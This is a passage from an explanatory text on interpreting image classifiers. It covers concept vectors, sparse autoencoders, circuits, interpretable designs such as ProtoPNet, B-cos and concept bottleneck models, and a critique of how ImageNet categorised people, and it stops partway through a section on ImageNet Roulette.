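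Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of the same activations. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information, so the next layer can undo it and the network's answers stay exactly the same. The number of distinct concepts detected fell by 80%, which is good evidence that training tends to line up some concepts with single units. It also means that a classifier could be just as accurate with almost no readable units, so accuracy doesn't guarantee that inspection will work.

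### Concepts as directions

The mixtures in that experiment are directions in activation space, where each unit in a layer is one axis. A layer with 256 units represents a picture as a point with 256 coordinates, and a weighted combination of units is a direction that may run between the axes. TCAV, a method by Kim and colleagues, uses such directions to test concepts that the user chooses.

To test "striped", the user collects some pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and the program records the activations that each picture produces at one layer. It then fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Next, the program takes a picture of a zebra and calculates how the "zebra" score would respond to a small step in that direction:

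sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the picture's activations, h computes the label's score from them, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose a layer has two activations, and v is (0.6, 0.8). The zebra score rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second. The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of all zebra pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. It doesn't measure how large the sensitivities are, so a score of 0.9 could come from very small effects in 90% of the pictures.

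Any two sets of pictures produce some boundary, even if the "concept" set is random. The program therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discards the concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5. In one layer, this test rejected "dotted" for the zebra class despite its high score.

Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras, as one would hope, but also that a "female" concept mattered for "apron". Using only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered most for "dumbbell" among the concepts they tried. Nobody had labelled arms or women for these networks, so the method can find associations with concepts that aren't among the labels.

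To check TCAV against a known answer, researchers wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each network relied on the caption. TCAV scores followed this closely for both reported classes, cabs and cucumbers. When 50 online workers looked at attribution maps for two of the networks, they picked the more important cue only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. This was a small test of two attribution methods, but it supports the complaint that maps are hard to turn into statements about concepts.

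TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. Fel and colleagues' method, also called CRAFT, looks for concepts in the activations themselves:

1. Collect pictures to which the classifier gives a certain label, including wrong answers, and cut them into crops.
2. Record the activations that each crop produces at a late layer, one row per crop, in a table A.
3. Find two smaller tables, U and W, with no negative numbers, that make the difference between A and UWᵀ as small as possible.
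4. Weaken the concepts at random, run the rest of the network, and measure how much each concept affects the score.
5. Use an attribution method such as Grad-CAM to find where each concept occurs in a photograph.

Each column of W is a pattern of activations that represents one concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one crop contains. If two concepts have the patterns (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), a crop with activations (4, 2, 6) contains two of each. Since no number is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. If the crops for a concept look like a mix of unrelated things, CRAFT repeats the procedure at an earlier layer on the 10% of crops that contain the most of that concept.

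The fourth step uses total Sobol indices, a measure from statistics. The index for concept i is the average variance in the score that remains when every other concept is held fixed, divided by the total variance:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all concepts except i)] / Var(Y)

If the score is three times the strength of one concept plus the strength of another, and both strengths vary equally, the first concept gets an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The ratio is 9 to 1 because variance grows with the square of the effect.

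Brown University's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images* describes the concepts CRAFT found for the tench, a freshwater fish. They included fins, heads, tails and eyes, and the torso had 60% of the total weight. Another was a white man's face, because many photographs of tench online show anglers holding up their catch. This concept came from the whole class, whereas a heatmap highlighting one angler's face might have looked like an accident.

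For the astronaut, CRAFT's two most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. Fel and colleagues suggest that the network responded to the astronaut's trousers as ski pants because its training data probably contained no spacesuits. This account is much more informative than the heatmap. However, people named the concepts by looking at the crops, and the explanation that shovel pictures often show people in ski pants clearing snow is a plausible guess about the training data.

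### Circuits and neurons for ideas

Knowing what units detect also makes it possible to interpret the weights between them. A large positive weight from unit 12 to unit 80 is hard to interpret on its own, but if unit 12 detects wheels and unit 80 detects cars, it suggests that the network uses wheels to recognise cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) built a research programme on this idea, proposing that networks contain meaningful features, that the weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Barez and colleagues trace modern mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside networks, partly to this programme.

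In InceptionV1, a convolutional network from Google, a car-detecting unit takes input from units that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. Its filter has positive weights for windows near the top and wheels near the bottom, so it responds most when the parts are arranged as they are in a car. A curve detector works similarly on a smaller scale. Earlier units that detect short segments along the curve raise its activation, and units that detect curves bending the opposite way lower it.

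In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out the curve-detecting algorithm from InceptionV1's weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network of their own. This is a more demanding check than looking at pictures, because a mistaken account of the algorithm is unlikely to produce working curve detectors. But curves are among the simplest features in InceptionV1, and the work required long study of a small part of the network.

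Inspection sometimes turns up features that nobody would have thought to test for. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of early units that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area, which can happen at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. TCAV would not have found them unless a user had already thought to test for that pattern.

The features in CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, are more abstract than those in InceptionV1. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a CLIP unit that responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to drawings of the character and to the written word "spider". By contrast, a face detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not much to drawings of them. According to OpenAI, most units in the version of CLIP it studied were easy to interpret,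 including units for emotions, art styles, famous people and regions of the world.

One unit in CLIP responded to both piggy banks and the text "$$$". The team predicted from this that writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog would make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank, and it did. They also found a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism, and a unit that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. An outside test could also have exposed these associations, but only if someone had chosen the right pictures.

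The team couldn't find a unit for San Francisco, although CLIP often recognised photographs taken there, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. They suspected the information was stored as a direction across many units or in some more complicated form. If so, inspecting units one by one won't reveal everything a network can do.

### Separating features that share units

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, like the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. It does this by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which works well if only a few features occur in any one picture.

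Sparse autoencoders try to recover the separate features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network trained on the activations of the first. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, study the common top-k version, which has these steps:

a = max(0, E(x − b) + c)

z = a, with all but the k largest entries set to zero

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the list of activations for a picture. The encoder E turns it into a much longer list, a, with one number per candidate feature. The top-k rule keeps only the strongest few, and the decoder D adds up their directions to rebuild the original activations. The vectors b and c are constants that training also adjusts. Training minimises the reconstruction loss,

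‖x − x̂‖²

the sum of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt activations. No one supplies names for the features. The idea is that if the program must rebuild every picture from a handful of directions, it will do best by finding directions that really recur.

Suppose a layer has two units but represents three features: "wheel" in the direction (1, 0), "fur" in the direction (0, 1) and "stripes" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A wheel of strength 3 produces activations of (3, 0), and stripes of strength 5 produce (3, 4). The first unit has the value 3 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a wheel from stripes.

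Now take a picture with activations (3.2, 4). With b and c at zero and the three directions as the rows of E, the encoder gives

- wheel: 3.2 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3.2
- fur: 3.2 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4
- stripes: 3.2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.12

With k = 1, only the stripes feature remains. The decoder returns 5.12 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.072, 4.096), and the loss is 0.128² + 0.096², or about 0.026. Keeping only the fur feature would give (0, 4) and a loss of 10.24.

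The example also shows how the method can go wrong. A picture with a wheel of strength 3 and fur of strength 4 has activations of (3, 4), the same as a picture with stripes of strength 5. The autoencoder will report stripes for both pictures, and the activations contain no information that could correct the mistake. Sparse autoencoders depend on the assumption that the explanation with fewer features is usually right.

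Jacquier and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on CLIP, on a similar model called SigLIP2, and on a vision transformer trained with labels. For CLIP on ImageNet, keeping 32 features per picture accounted for 77.5% of the variance in the activations, and keeping 128 raised this to 87.3%. But the features also became less distinct and therefore harder to read. A score for how similar each feature's top pictures are to one another fell from 0.498 to 0.424.

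They improved the trade-off slightly by adding a penalty for features that are active but miss the top k. With k = 32, the score rose to 0.526 for CLIP, and from 0.346 to 0.474 for the transformer trained with labels, while reconstruction hardly changed. On average, 28% of the pictures that activated an improved CLIP feature had that feature's most common label, up from 22%. A low percentage isn't always a fault, since a good "striped" feature should respond to tigers as well as zebras. These figures don't measure whether the features mean what their top pictures suggest.

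Features also exist at different scales. A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the picture, and many also keep one for the whole picture, called the class token. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, trained one autoencoder on CLIP's patches and another on its final image representation. They then learned a table of links that predicts each whole-image feature from a few patch features, and checked it against a dataset that lists the parts of 11 kinds of object, such as a bird's head, wings and tail. In their best configuration, about 90% of the links they found were correct, and these covered 89% of the links in the dataset. A simpler method that counted which features occurred together found 62.5% of the dataset's links. These percentages cover only the features that the researchers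 had first matched to known objects and parts, a small fraction of the thousands the autoencoders learned.

### Changing features and replacing layers

Finding a feature in the activations does not prove that the classifier uses it. The direct test is to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the input when they removed the copyright tag from the horse pictures.

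In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders*, Benou and Riklin Raviv weaken or strengthen a patch feature in one region, pass the change through the table of links, and recalculate the prediction. The prediction comes from a new linear classifier that takes the whole-image features as input, so the result shows what that classifier uses, which may differ from what CLIP uses to match pictures and text.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use changes to find out what a feature means. Two features can respond to the same birds in the same places even though one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. To separate them, Gu and colleagues change one feature and turn the edited activations back into a picture. For a patch with activations h, they compute

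h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

where z is the feature's strength, w is its direction in the decoder, and γ sets the change. A γ of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it alone and 2 doubles it. In the example above, removing stripes from (3.2, 4) leaves (0.128, −0.096), the part that the autoencoder had failed to explain. Keeping this remainder prevents the autoencoder's errors from passing for effects of the edit. A separate network then generates a picture from the edited patches.

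They tested this on 1,000 features from DINOv3, an image model that Meta trained without labels, and SigLIP 2. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, received different kinds of evidence about a feature and had to choose which of two new photographs would activate it more. For DINOv3 features on bird photographs from the NABirds dataset, it was right 66.3% of the time with only the top pictures, and 68.2% with the edited pictures as well. Adding pictures that barely activated the feature helped more, raising accuracy to 73.0%. All three kinds together gave 74.8%, which still left about a quarter of the answers wrong. On ImageNet, the edited pictures slightly lowered accuracy for DINOv3, so the edits seem to help only a little, and only with fine distinctions. Some of what appears in the generated pictures may also come from the generator, which is the same problem that feature visualisation had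 with its second network.

A transcoder is a more ambitious test, because it replaces part of the network. Each layer of a vision transformer first exchanges information between patches and then processes every patch separately in a small network called an MLP. A sparse autoencoder takes activations at one point and rebuilds the same activations. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, using sparse features in between, so it can do the MLP's job. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, use a version in which features from every earlier layer can contribute:

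ŷⱼ = Σ over i ≤ j of zᵢWᵢⱼ

where ŷⱼ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer j, zᵢ is the list of active features in layer i, and Wᵢⱼ holds the weights that carry them to layer j. Since the output is a plain sum, as in the four-pixel classifier, it divides exactly into a contribution from each layer.

On two versions of CLIP, the transcoders' predicted outputs usually accounted for 89% to 95% of the variance in the real MLP outputs, with the largest errors in the middle layers. CLIP kept its accuracy when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs with transcoders only in later layers, or in all layers but only for the class token. Replacing everything is harder because errors in one layer carry into the next. Keeping the contributions of the four highest-scoring layers out of twelve was enough to recover the original accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring layer reduced it substantially.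 These results show that the layer scores reflect something the model depends on. They don't yet show what the individual features in those layers are, or how patches exchange information.

If different networks learn the same features, researchers will not have to start again with every new model. The best-established example is still a simple feature, the curve. *Curve Detectors* reports units that detect curves in every vision model its authors had explored in detail. To look for more complex shared features, researchers can use crosscoders, which learn one set of sparse features that reconstructs the activations of several layers or models at once. A feature that helps reconstruct the activations of more than one model is a candidate for being shared.

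*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) compares a vision transformer with itself at different stages of training. It treats two features as similar if they rank the same pictures in roughly the same order. Features often moved between layers early in training, more often towards earlier layers than later ones, and those in the deeper layers stabilised first. A feature without a match is ambiguous, both here and in comparisons between different models. The other network may lack the feature, or its autoencoder may have split it into several features or mixed it with something else.

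## Building classifiers whose reasons can be read: the case for interpretable design

Attribution maps and feature inspection both start from a finished classifier trained for accuracy alone. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision can send someone to prison or miss a tumour, people should instead use models that they can read from the beginning.

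Her central argument is that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader can't tell whether it is right in a given case.

A second model built to explain a classifier can match most of its predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the available data, so an explanatory model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. Its explanation would be that a defendant was flagged for being black, although the original model never used race.

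### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin's argument works well against explanations that approximate the whole model, such as a small decision tree fitted to a network's answers. It works less well against explanations of a single prediction, which are narrower in scope. For example, the finding that blacking out a patch lowers the "horse" score by 3 points can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

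Many networks can be summarized exactly for any one photograph. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) note in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that a network made of linear layers and steps that set negative values to zero acts on any one input as a single linear function. But people generally can't make sense of that function's weights. An explanation can therefore be faithful without replacing the model, but it is hard to make it readable as well.

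Rudin's criticism that explanations leave out too much is stronger for images. She shows two attention maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one with the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same, yet someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

Critics of Rudin usually argue that opaque models are more accurate and easier to train. She calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy, but her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the team gained more by interpreting the results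 and correcting the data.

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate, readable models. A finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly the best accuracy. She calls these models a Rashomon set and conjectures that a large set probably contains at least one readable model, though this doesn't show how to find it. She accepts that the search can be computationally hard, that experts must first decide what counts as readable in their field, and that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision.

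She suggests two possible rules for high-stakes uses. One would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both rules depend on someone building an interpretable model, and researchers have tried several designs for images.

### Adding up evidence from patches

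The toy classifier with four pixels was readable because its score was a plain sum. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, recover some of that simplicity with a design they call BagNet. They modified ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, so that its top layer examines each small patch of the photograph separately. The network computes 2,048 features for a patch, and a linear classifier turns them into evidence for each label. The label's score is the average over all the patches:

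score = (1/N) Σₚ w · h(p)

Here h(p) is the list of features for patch p, w holds the label's weights, and N is the number of patches. A heatmap of this evidence shows the model's own calculation, so it can't differ from what the model computes.

The patches that provided the most evidence showed that the models relied on several shortcuts. BagNets often identified a tench by the angler's fingers in front of a greenish background. One labelled a photograph of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces resembled those of a green apple. BagNets also ignore how parts fit together, so a photograph of five loose wheels would provide more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

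BagNets using patches 33 pixels square ranked the correct label among their top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. BagNets processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for the original ResNet-50. A deep network still processes each patch, so a user can see exactly how much the fingers counted but not how the network recognised them.

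### One linear map for each photograph

B-cos networks also divide the score exactly among the pixels, without restricting the network to small patches. Böhle (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, introduced the idea, which changes the basic unit of the network. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1 and multiplies the usual weighted sum by an extra factor:

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 when the input x points in the same direction as the weights ŵ, and 0 when it is at right angles to them. Suppose B is 2 and the weights are (0.6, 0.8). The input (3, 4) points in the same direction as the weights, so the output is 5. The input (5, 0) has the same length, but its weighted sum is 3 and its cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Since a unit produces its largest output only when its input resembles its weights, training pushes the weights towards patterns that help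 to identify the label.

For a given photograph, the extra factor at each unit is just a number. Each layer then multiplies its input by a fixed table of weights, and multiplying the tables together gives a single table for the whole network:

f(x) = W(x)x

Each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight in W(x). B-cos networks have no added constants, so the contributions add up to the score. Unlike the toy classifier's weights, the weights in W(x) change with the photograph, so the map is exact but explains only that photograph's score.

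These networks describe each pixel with six numbers: its red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each value. This lets researchers display the weights in colour. It also lets a black pixel, encoded as (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), receive credit, whereas Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives it zero credit.

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *B-cosification* that retraining a large model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so they convert existing networks instead. An ordinary network is equivalent to a B-cos network with B set to 1 and some added constants, so they remove the constants, raise B to 2 and continue training for a while. Conversion was 4.7 times faster than training a B-cos network from scratch to the same accuracy for a convolutional network, and 9 times faster for a small vision transformer. They also converted CLIP.

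### "This looks like that"

Birdwatchers often explain an identification by comparing parts of the bird with examples they know. Rudin's group built a classifier that works by such comparisons, called ProtoPNet. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained it on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers.
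2. The program computes the squared distance, d², between each patch's list and each stored prototype. There are ten prototypes per species.
3. It converts the distances to similarity scores and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

The similarity formula is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match to a clay-coloured sparrow's head scored 3.954, while the best match to a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. If ε is negligible, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

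Training first moves patches closer to prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so a user can see the example the classifier uses for comparison. Finally, it adjusts the weights in step 4, pushing those between a prototype and other species towards zero to discourage reasons such as "it is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

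The weak point is the distance in step 2. Brendel and Bethge object that two images can have similar lists of numbers without sharing anything a person would recognise. Even when a match looks right, the explanation doesn't show whether it is based on colour, shape or texture. The box around the matching part also comes from stretching a 7 by 7 grid over the photograph, so, as in Grad-CAM, a cell may depend on pixels outside the area it covers.

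### Concepts first, then the label

A concept bottleneck model gives its reasons in words. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the classifier into two parts. The first, g, predicts named concepts from the photograph, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second, f, predicts the label from the concepts alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

For birds, f was a single linear layer, so each concept's contribution to a species' score was its value times a weight. Suppose such a model has to choose between two cuckoos using three concepts, with these invented weights:

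| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for "black-billed cuckoo" | Weight for "yellow-billed cuckoo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black beak | 0.3 | 4 | −2 |
| Yellow beak | 0.6 | −2 | 4 |
| White belly | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The black-billed cuckoo scores 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.9 = 0.9 and the yellow-billed cuckoo scores −0.6 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 2.7, so the model predicts "yellow-billed cuckoo". A user who doesn't know the species but can see that the beak is black can correct the first value from 0.3 to 1. The scores then become 3.7 and 1.3, and the prediction changes to "black-billed cuckoo".

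Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, f learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version it learns from g's predictions. The joint version trains both parts together to minimise

label loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Joint training gave the most accurate labels for birds, but it also gives the concept scores room to carry information about the label that their names don't cover, a problem known as leakage. Corrections can then backfire. On knee X-rays, a joint model with λ at 0.01 did slightly worse after the researchers replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones.

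The X-ray models graded arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowed joint space. With better training, correcting two of these concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made the corrections using the recorded values, and no doctors were involved in the test.

Concepts also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard model misclassified 63% of the test images, while the concept models misclassified 48% to 50%, which is still poor. A concept such as black wings occurs in many species and therefore on many backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting it.

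### Choosing concepts and linking them

Koh and colleagues needed people to label the concepts in the training pictures. Many newer models don't need this labelling. Instead, a language model generates a list of concepts, and CLIP or a similar model scores each picture against them. Someone still has to check that the list suits the task.

High accuracy doesn't show that a classifier relies on its concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that many recent designs use one linear step from image features to concepts and another from concepts to the label. Two linear steps in a row amount to one, so the concepts in between may make no difference. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. After the researchers added a non-linear step between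 the image features and the concepts, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to check a list before training. They take the 100 concepts that best match a picture, convert the match scores into probabilities p, and compute the entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum, about 4.61 for 100 concepts, when all match equally well. On the ImageNet categories, average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The difference was much smaller for birds, where attributes chosen by people averaged 4.31 and concepts from Roman law 4.49. The measure may therefore be less useful for finely divided categories.

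*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks concepts by relevance minus redundancy. "Has a touch pad", for example, scores 0.0344, with a relevance of 0.0370 and a redundancy of 0.0026. Two entries named "is red" score 0.0307 and 0.0020, so a concept's name doesn't fully identify it.

Concepts also depend on one another. In the cuckoo example, the model still gave "yellow beak" a value of 0.6 after the user said the beak was black. Koh and colleagues handled such cases by correcting all the colours of one body part together, but that doesn't help with links between parts. Park (2026) notes in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too.

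Park's model learns a set of typical combinations of concepts, called latent classes, and estimates how likely each one is for a given photograph. A correction makes the combinations that agree with it more likely, by Bayes' rule:

new weight of class k = πₖLₖ / Σⱼ πⱼLⱼ

where πₖ is the weight before the correction and Lₖ is the probability of the corrected value in class k. Suppose the cuckoo model has two classes. The dark-beaked class has weight 0.25, with probabilities of 0.9 for a black beak and 0.15 for a yellow one. The pale-beaked class has weight 0.75, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.75. Together they give the original predictions of 0.3 and 0.6. When the user confirms a black beak, the weight of the dark-beaked class rises to 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 0.75, and the probability of a yellow beak falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

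On CUB, five corrections raised the accuracy of Park's model to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a model that treated concepts as independent and 87.5% for an earlier method of linking them. The dataset probably makes this approach look better than it would be in practice, where birds of the same species vary and users make mistakes. Following Koh and colleagues, Park used the same concept labels for every bird of a species, so a few correct answers can nearly identify the species.

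### Named concepts for every patch

Most concept models score the photograph as a whole, so a user can't check which part of it a concept came from. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken address this with the Language-aligned Concept Foundation Model (CFM). They presented it in September 2026, according to *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw. Jonas Fischer, who heads the group, says in the release that people need to know the basis of a decision to check "whether it is correct for the right reasons".

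Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, take CLIP's description of each patch and smooth the descriptions so that similar neighbouring patches agree. A sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features then represents each patch by about 12 active features, which serve as the concepts. Training requires the first group of features to reconstruct the patch without the others, then a larger group, and so on. This encourages the early features to capture broad concepts and the later ones to add detail.

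To find which concepts belong together, the program calculates how often concept i is active in patches where concept j is active, giving more weight to patches where j is strong. If the result exceeds a threshold, i becomes a parent of j, as "ship boat" is of "sailboat". Patches help here because "cow" and "field" often appear in the same photograph but less often in the same patch. The program names each concept with the closest entry from a large vocabulary in CLIP's text space. For a detailed concept, it first adds the parents' directions to the concept's own, which improves the names.

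To classify photographs, the researchers pool each concept's strength over the patches and train a linear classifier on the results. The explanation lists the concepts, the percentage each one contributed, and the regions where it was active. The same concepts can also explain segmentation, the task of assigning each pixel to an object. CFM averaged 41.3 across eight segmentation benchmarks, compared with 41.4 for the opaque model it builds on. In a captioning system, removing the "cake" concept removed the mention of cake from the caption but kept the mention of the drink.

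Five online workers rated each of about 1,000 concepts from its top pictures and active regions. They found more than half mostly or completely consistent. Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that the names still need improvement. Doubling the number of features to about 16,000 left ImageNet accuracy unchanged but lowered a measure of concept consistency from 0.465 to 0.418.

### The cost in accuracy

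The early accuracy comparisons are now mostly of historical interest. In 2018, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below that of the matching opaque network to 2.9 points above it, and Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% by adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets. In 2023, Böhle and colleagues found that the best B-cos networks exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet, similar to conventional networks.

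| Year | Readable design | Test | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ProtoPNet, six versions | CUB, cropped photographs | 76.1–80.2% | 74.6–82.3% |
| 2020 | Concept bottleneck, joint training | CUB | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| 2026 | Concept bottleneck on ResNet-50 | 100 ImageNet categories | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| 2026 | Concept bottleneck on ResNet-50 | Places365 (scenes) | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| 2026 | Concept bottleneck on Perception Encoder | 100 ImageNet categories | 96.1% | 96.6% |
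| 2026 | CFM on CLIP | ImageNet | 78.9% | 80.2% |
| 2026 | CFM on CLIP | Places365 (scenes) | 55.4% | 55.1% |

How much accuracy interpretable classifiers now lose depends heavily on the network that supplies the image features. With the older ResNet-50, Tapli and colleagues' concept model lost 6 points on objects and 12 on scenes, even after it was trained to imitate the opaque model. With Perception Encoder, a much stronger network, it lost less than half a point on objects. CFM loses 1.3 points on ImageNet and nothing on scenes. Some other concept models in Wittenmayer and colleagues' comparison do slightly better on ImageNet, up to 79.5%, but they don't show where in the image their concepts are.

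In the 2026 comparisons, the opaque model is a linear classifier on the same image features, so they measure the accuracy lost by adding a layer of concepts, not the gap to the best classifier anyone could build. The interpretable designs make only the last steps readable and leave the network that computes the features opaque. This is less than Rudin asked for, and it is part of the reason the loss has become so small. Her weaker rule would still be useful here, because a hospital choosing between two classifiers built on CLIP could see that the opaque one is about a point more accurate and decide whether that is worth losing the list of reasons.

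## Examining the images, labels and categories: the case for starting with the dataset

A concept bottleneck model can show which concepts led it to classify a bird as a yellow-billed cuckoo. The same design could classify photographs of people with labels such as "loser", a category that ImageNet had and that included a picture of a child wearing sunglasses. The listed concepts might match the model's computation exactly, but they would not explain why anyone thought a photograph could show that someone is a loser.

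In *Excavating AI* (2019), the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen argue that the people who make a dataset shape a classifier before it learns anything, by deciding which things exist, which of them a picture can show, and who gets to name them. Crawford and Paglen spent two years studying hundreds of image collections. Training fits the weights to the dataset makers' decisions. Someone who inspects the weights may find out which patterns raise the score for a category such as "loser", but the weights don't record that somebody chose the category.

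### Three layers

Crawford and Paglen divide a training set into three layers. The top layer is the taxonomy, which is the whole set of categories and how they are nested. The second is the individual classes, such as "apple", and the third is the individual pictures with their labels. They argue that every layer contains political assumptions, and their main evidence is ImageNet's 2,833 categories of people.

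In the taxonomy, "human body" came under "natural object", and the only kinds of adult body were male and female. "Hermaphrodite" was in a different branch, under "person", then "sensualist", then "bisexual". The assumption is in how the categories are arranged, so nobody would notice it by looking at a single picture. Libraries have had the same problem. The Library of Congress filed books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until 1972, when campaigners persuaded it to stop.

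Some of ImageNet's classes may not correspond to anything a camera can record. Crawford and Paglen borrow an idea from the linguist George Lakoff, that "apple" is a more typical noun than "light", and "light" a more typical one than "health". ImageNet treated all its nouns alike, so "debtor", "snob" and "kleptomaniac" were categories in the same way as "tennis player". It also had separate classes for assistant professors and associate professors, who differ by academic rank. Anyone who trains a classifier on such classes assumes that the members of each class have something visible in common. Crawford and Paglen compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces.

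A pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob", and a toddler in dirty clothes holding a doll was labelled "toy". A young man drinking beer was labelled "alcoholic". If a classifier learned that last label, an attribution map that highlighted the beer would probably be faithful and would also look convincing, but neither property would help a reader see that one beer is no evidence of alcoholism.

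Crawford and Paglen conclude that no set of categories is neutral, so deleting offensive words or balancing the number of pictures per group cannot make a dataset neutral. Their examples support this much better for categories of people than for categories of objects. They accept that "apple" is reasonably uncontroversial, and calling it political would do little to help someone decide whether to trust a fruit classifier.

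### ImageNet Roulette

To show what happens when the person labels are used, Crawford and Paglen trained a classifier on only those categories, leaving out proper nouns, and put it online in 2019 as ImageNet Roulette. Anyone could upload a photograph. A separate program detected any faces and passed them to the classifier, which returned the picture with a box around each face and a label for the person. If the program found no face, the classifier labelled the whole scene.

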